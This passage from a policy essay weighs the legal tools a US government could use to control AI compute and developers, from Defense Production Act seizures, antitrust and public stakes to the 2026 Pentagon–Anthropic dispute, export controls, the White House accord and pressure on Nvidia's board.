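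Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who cited the Act to seize Colossus 1 would therefore be in much the same legal position as Truman.

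A US president who wanted to take over privately owned compute could turn to the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. That law covers "articles or materials", and it isn't clear that cloud computing is either. The law would apply more clearly to a chip factory, but most of the factories that make the leading AI chips are in Taiwan.

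The government must pay even for a lawful seizure, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court considered the Army's takeover of an Omaha laundry during the Second World War. It held that the Army owed more than the value of using the building and machines, because the laundry had been unable to serve its regular customers for years and might have lost them for good. A cloud company could make the same claim about customers who moved elsewhere during a seizure.

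The price depends on whether the government wants the chips or the company. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At $30,000 each, that many new chips would cost about $36 billion, and most of the money would go to the hyperscalers that own the chips Anthropic uses. Taking Anthropic itself would cost far more, since investors valued it at $965 billion in mid-2026 (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), and its researchers could still resign.

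Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls this "a sovereignty question". A few unelected executives are building something that some of their own staff think could kill everyone. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance above 10% within a decade. The public can't see inside the companies, so it can't tell whether such warnings are true or meant to raise share prices.

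These are good reasons for public control, but they don't show that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman thinks the Defense Production Act could be "the lever of victory", but the Act doesn't authorize confiscation, and a law that did would have to comply with the Fifth Amendment. His proposal also fits badly with his own fear that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. If a president seized the models under a defence law, the officials who run the security state would control them directly.

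### Duties to serve and antitrust

A legislature can leave the owners in place and require them to serve the public. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a state limit on what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. A few firms owned the warehouses, and nearly all the grain from a large part of the country had to pass through them. Modern utilities have to serve everyone in their area at reasonable rates and can't cut off a customer without a good reason. In return, regulators must let them earn a fair profit.

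Such a duty would stop a cloud company from dropping the opposition party that rents 16 chips from it, whether because the owner disliked the party or because the president had asked. Few other instruments protect a customer from both the owner and the president. But a cloud company should drop a customer who is attacking hospitals, so the law would need exceptions for misuse, and whoever interpreted them would have some of the power that the duty was meant to remove. An independent regulator that publishes its reasons, and whose decisions can be appealed in court, would be safer in that role than the company or the White House.

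A duty to serve would be harder to impose on model developers than on companies that rent out chips, because renting out chips looks much less like speech than deciding what a model will write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about which posts to show in its feed are protected speech. A developer might argue that its choices about what its model won't write are protected too.

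Antitrust law can preserve independent decision-makers or create new ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the concentration index for the five leading developers' compute would rise by twice the product of their shares, or

2 × 28.4 × 19.4 = 1,102

from about 2,220 to about 3,320. Under the US agencies' 2023 guidelines, an increase of more than 100 in a market that ends up above 1,800 is enough to presume that a merger is harmful. The agencies would normally measure sales instead of chips, and the market for using frontier models is less concentrated, but a merger of these two would still be hard to defend.

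A company that grew without mergers is much harder to break up, because antitrust law punishes anticompetitive conduct and not size. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, it would grow 81-fold during a four-year case. Presidents can influence which companies the Justice Department sues, so they can also use antitrust as a threat. But this threat is weaker than an order that takes effect at once, because the department must first persuade a judge.

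### Shares, vetoes and a public authority

The US government has begun buying stakes in companies it considers strategic. Observer counts $30.8 billion committed to 49 equity and similar deals since January 2025. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel includes no board seat or right to information, and officials agreed to vote with Intel's board. Such a stake gives the public some of the profit but almost no control. Observer argues that future stakes should carry binding conditions on national security oversight that outlast the administration that made the deal.

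AI developers may be the next companies to come under partial public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and officials and developers have reportedly held early talks about federal stakes. Adam Thierer opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalisation, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks either would have officials choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He argues that people learn which ideas work through competition, because it lets many people try them. He would rather use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

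Thierer's objection is strong when the government buys into selected companies, because it then has a reason to favour them over their rivals. Owning a share of every company would avoid that problem, but the government would then lose money when its own rules cut the industry's profits. If it owned half the industry, a safety rule that cut profits by $10 billion a year would cost the government $5 billion.

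Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals that separate income from control. The public could hold nonvoting shares and receive dividends, which would spread the profits without giving officials new power over the companies. Governments could also hold "golden shares", which carry a veto when public safety is at risk. A veto over an unsafe release might be valuable, but it matters who holds it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a golden share whose terms let Trump exercise the veto himself.

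Kim's main model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River to make explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down and in 1933 created the TVA, which still owns dams and power stations.

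A compute authority of this kind would add a large public owner alongside the hyperscalers without taking anything from them, but it would be expensive at a scale that mattered. About 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025. At $30,000 each, 5% of them would have cost $30 billion, roughly the value of all 49 equity deals. If the world's stock tripled the next year, keeping a 5% share would cost another $60 billion at the same price.

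The authority would also need protection from the president. He appoints the TVA's directors with the Senate's consent, and in 2025 Trump dismissed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum. A compute authority with the same rules could end up under the president's control. Congress could give the states, universities and courts a role in choosing directors, although the Supreme Court limits how far it can restrict a president's power to dismiss officials.

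### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful use". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said publicly that officials had threatened to declare the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to remove the limits. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security.

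The Pentagon carried out the threat to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It relied on two procurement laws, and two courts reached opposite results because the laws define "supply chain risk" differently.

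One law applies only if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract is not such an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's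 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the exclusion remains in force.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the decision because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since elected representatives should decide what an army may do, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But a promise to act lawfully rules out only what the law already forbids, and Congress has passed no general ban on fully autonomous weapons. Until it does, a supplier's contract may be one of the few limits that anyone outside the Pentagon can enforce.

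The ruling didn't give the Pentagon command of Claude. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the government's business, while its reported valuation rose above $900 billion. A small supplier that depends on defence contracts couldn't have afforded to refuse. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning might cover a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Hegseth therefore has modest power over one very rich company but great power over military suppliers as a whole, and that power tends to leave the armed forces with suppliers who will accept any lawful use.

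### A private letter from the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department used a private letter to issue the 12 June order that cut off foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report that lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all. No court ruled on the question, because the department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

The government cited a flaw that Amazon had reported in Fable's safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), so the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, slightly overstates its case when it says that the administration imposed the controls "with little to no justification". Cato's complaint that officials never published criteria for imposing or lifting such controls is stronger, because without them neither the company nor the public could tell whether the reason was good enough.

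Anthropic also had to make commitments in return. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Congress had not voted for these duties, though they may be sensible for a frontier developer, and they applied to one company that badly needed its product back on sale.

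OpenAI seems to have learned from the case. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". A company left off the list has nowhere to appeal, though officials may choose well. According to Cato, Michael has since said that the government will probably use export controls again on a developer that doesn't "cooperate".

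### The White House accord

By the summer, the White House had begun settling rules with the companies in private. It met the main developers in early August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a public accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the arrangement.

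The accord is not based on any statute, and no one can sue to enforce it as law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, much as banks chose the agencies that overrated their mortgage securities before the 2008 crash.

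The promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face the same charge. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. A statute would let a court compel every developer to comply, including those that didn't sign, and a president couldn't quietly exempt a company he favored.

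### Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after reports about his private life raised security concerns, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. *The Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had meanwhile discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage to get Huang reinstated. One of the three, an administration official, said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a news site that relayed the report.

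The Pentagon denies this. An anonymous official said that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, his deputy nor the under secretary had made such a proposal (Hindustan Times, *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*). The *Post*'s three sources were also anonymous, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even on the *Post*'s account, it is unclear whether anyone passed a threat to Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors hadn't seen the talks as a threat.

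The Act does not authorize anyone to appoint a chief executive. Bill Greenwalt, who studies it at the American Enterprise Institute, told the *Post* that its text doesn't support tying up Nvidia in government contracts for this purpose, and that export controls would have put more pressure on the company.

Trump has confirmed that he called into an Nvidia board meeting to press for Huang's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that the board acknowledged receiving input from senior levels of the government. Nvidia needs licences to sell its AI chips in China, so its directors had reason to listen. Because Trump used no legal power, there was no order for a court to strike down. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown University,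 told the *Post* that the administration prefers "getting five companies in a room and kind of telling them what to do" to writing regulations.

The episode also matters for the September accord, which Nvidia had signed eight weeks earlier and relies on independent directors. According to Observer, Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, and said on the day it reinstated Huang that a new compliance chief would report to the board. A week later, it decided that the chief would also report to Huang. Nvidia hasn't explained the change, though it may have good reasons for it.

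Congress can at least ask about a telephone call that no court could review. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, said that Nvidia's executives and directors "still owe Congress answers". The committee arranged for Huang to testify in December.

### Who can stop an order

The instruments differ most in who can start them and who can stop them.

| Instrument | Who can start it | Who can stop it |
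|---|---|---|
| Priority order | The president or an official he authorises | Courts, if it exceeds the Act; Congress, by letting the Act lapse |
| Seizure with compensation | The president, if a statute allows it | Courts; Congress, by refusing the money |
| Duty to serve | A legislature, usually through a regulator | Courts; a later legislature |
| Antitrust suit | Government lawyers, states or private parties | The judge, who must rule before anything happens |
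| Equity stake | Executive departments, with the company's consent | The company's directors; Congress |
| Public authority | Congress | Congress; the president, by dismissing directors |
| Export control on one company | The Commerce Department | Courts, within narrow limits; Congress, by changing the law |
| Voluntary accord | The president and the companies | Any company, by breaking its promise |

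Legislatures and courts have a role in every formal instrument, but often only after the order has taken effect. Judge Lin ruled 177 days after Hegseth's determination, nearly the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed for removing Anthropic's products. The appeals court took another 29 days. Judges can move faster, as they did in 1952, but a company that loses its customers in the first week may settle before any judge hears the case.

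Officials sometimes need to act within hours. If the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards had been as serious as they feared, waiting for a hearing could have let criminals attack hospitals. In ordinary lawsuits, a federal judge can respond to an emergency by issuing a temporary order without hearing the other side, but the order generally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule for AI models, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to justify its action to a judge by 26 June.

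Expiry dates help Congress even more. To take back a permanent power from the president, Congress must pass a bill, and it needs two-thirds of both houses if he vetoes it. Either house can end an expiring power by refusing to renew it. Most of the Defense Production Act expires, which gives Congress a regular chance to attach conditions, such as a duty to report every priority order for compute. The export control law of 2018 has no expiry date, which may be one reason presidents find it convenient.

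Congress could also require a judge's approval before the executive commands more than a set share of any company's compute. In the earlier example of a president who gives five companies an unlawful order, the companies had only a 3% chance of stopping him by themselves. If a judge also had to approve the order, and had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping it would be

1 − (0.97 × 0.2) = 0.81

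The 80% figure is an assumption, and it matters only if the president obeys the judge. President Truman did obey, returning the steel mills in 1952 on the day the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of them.
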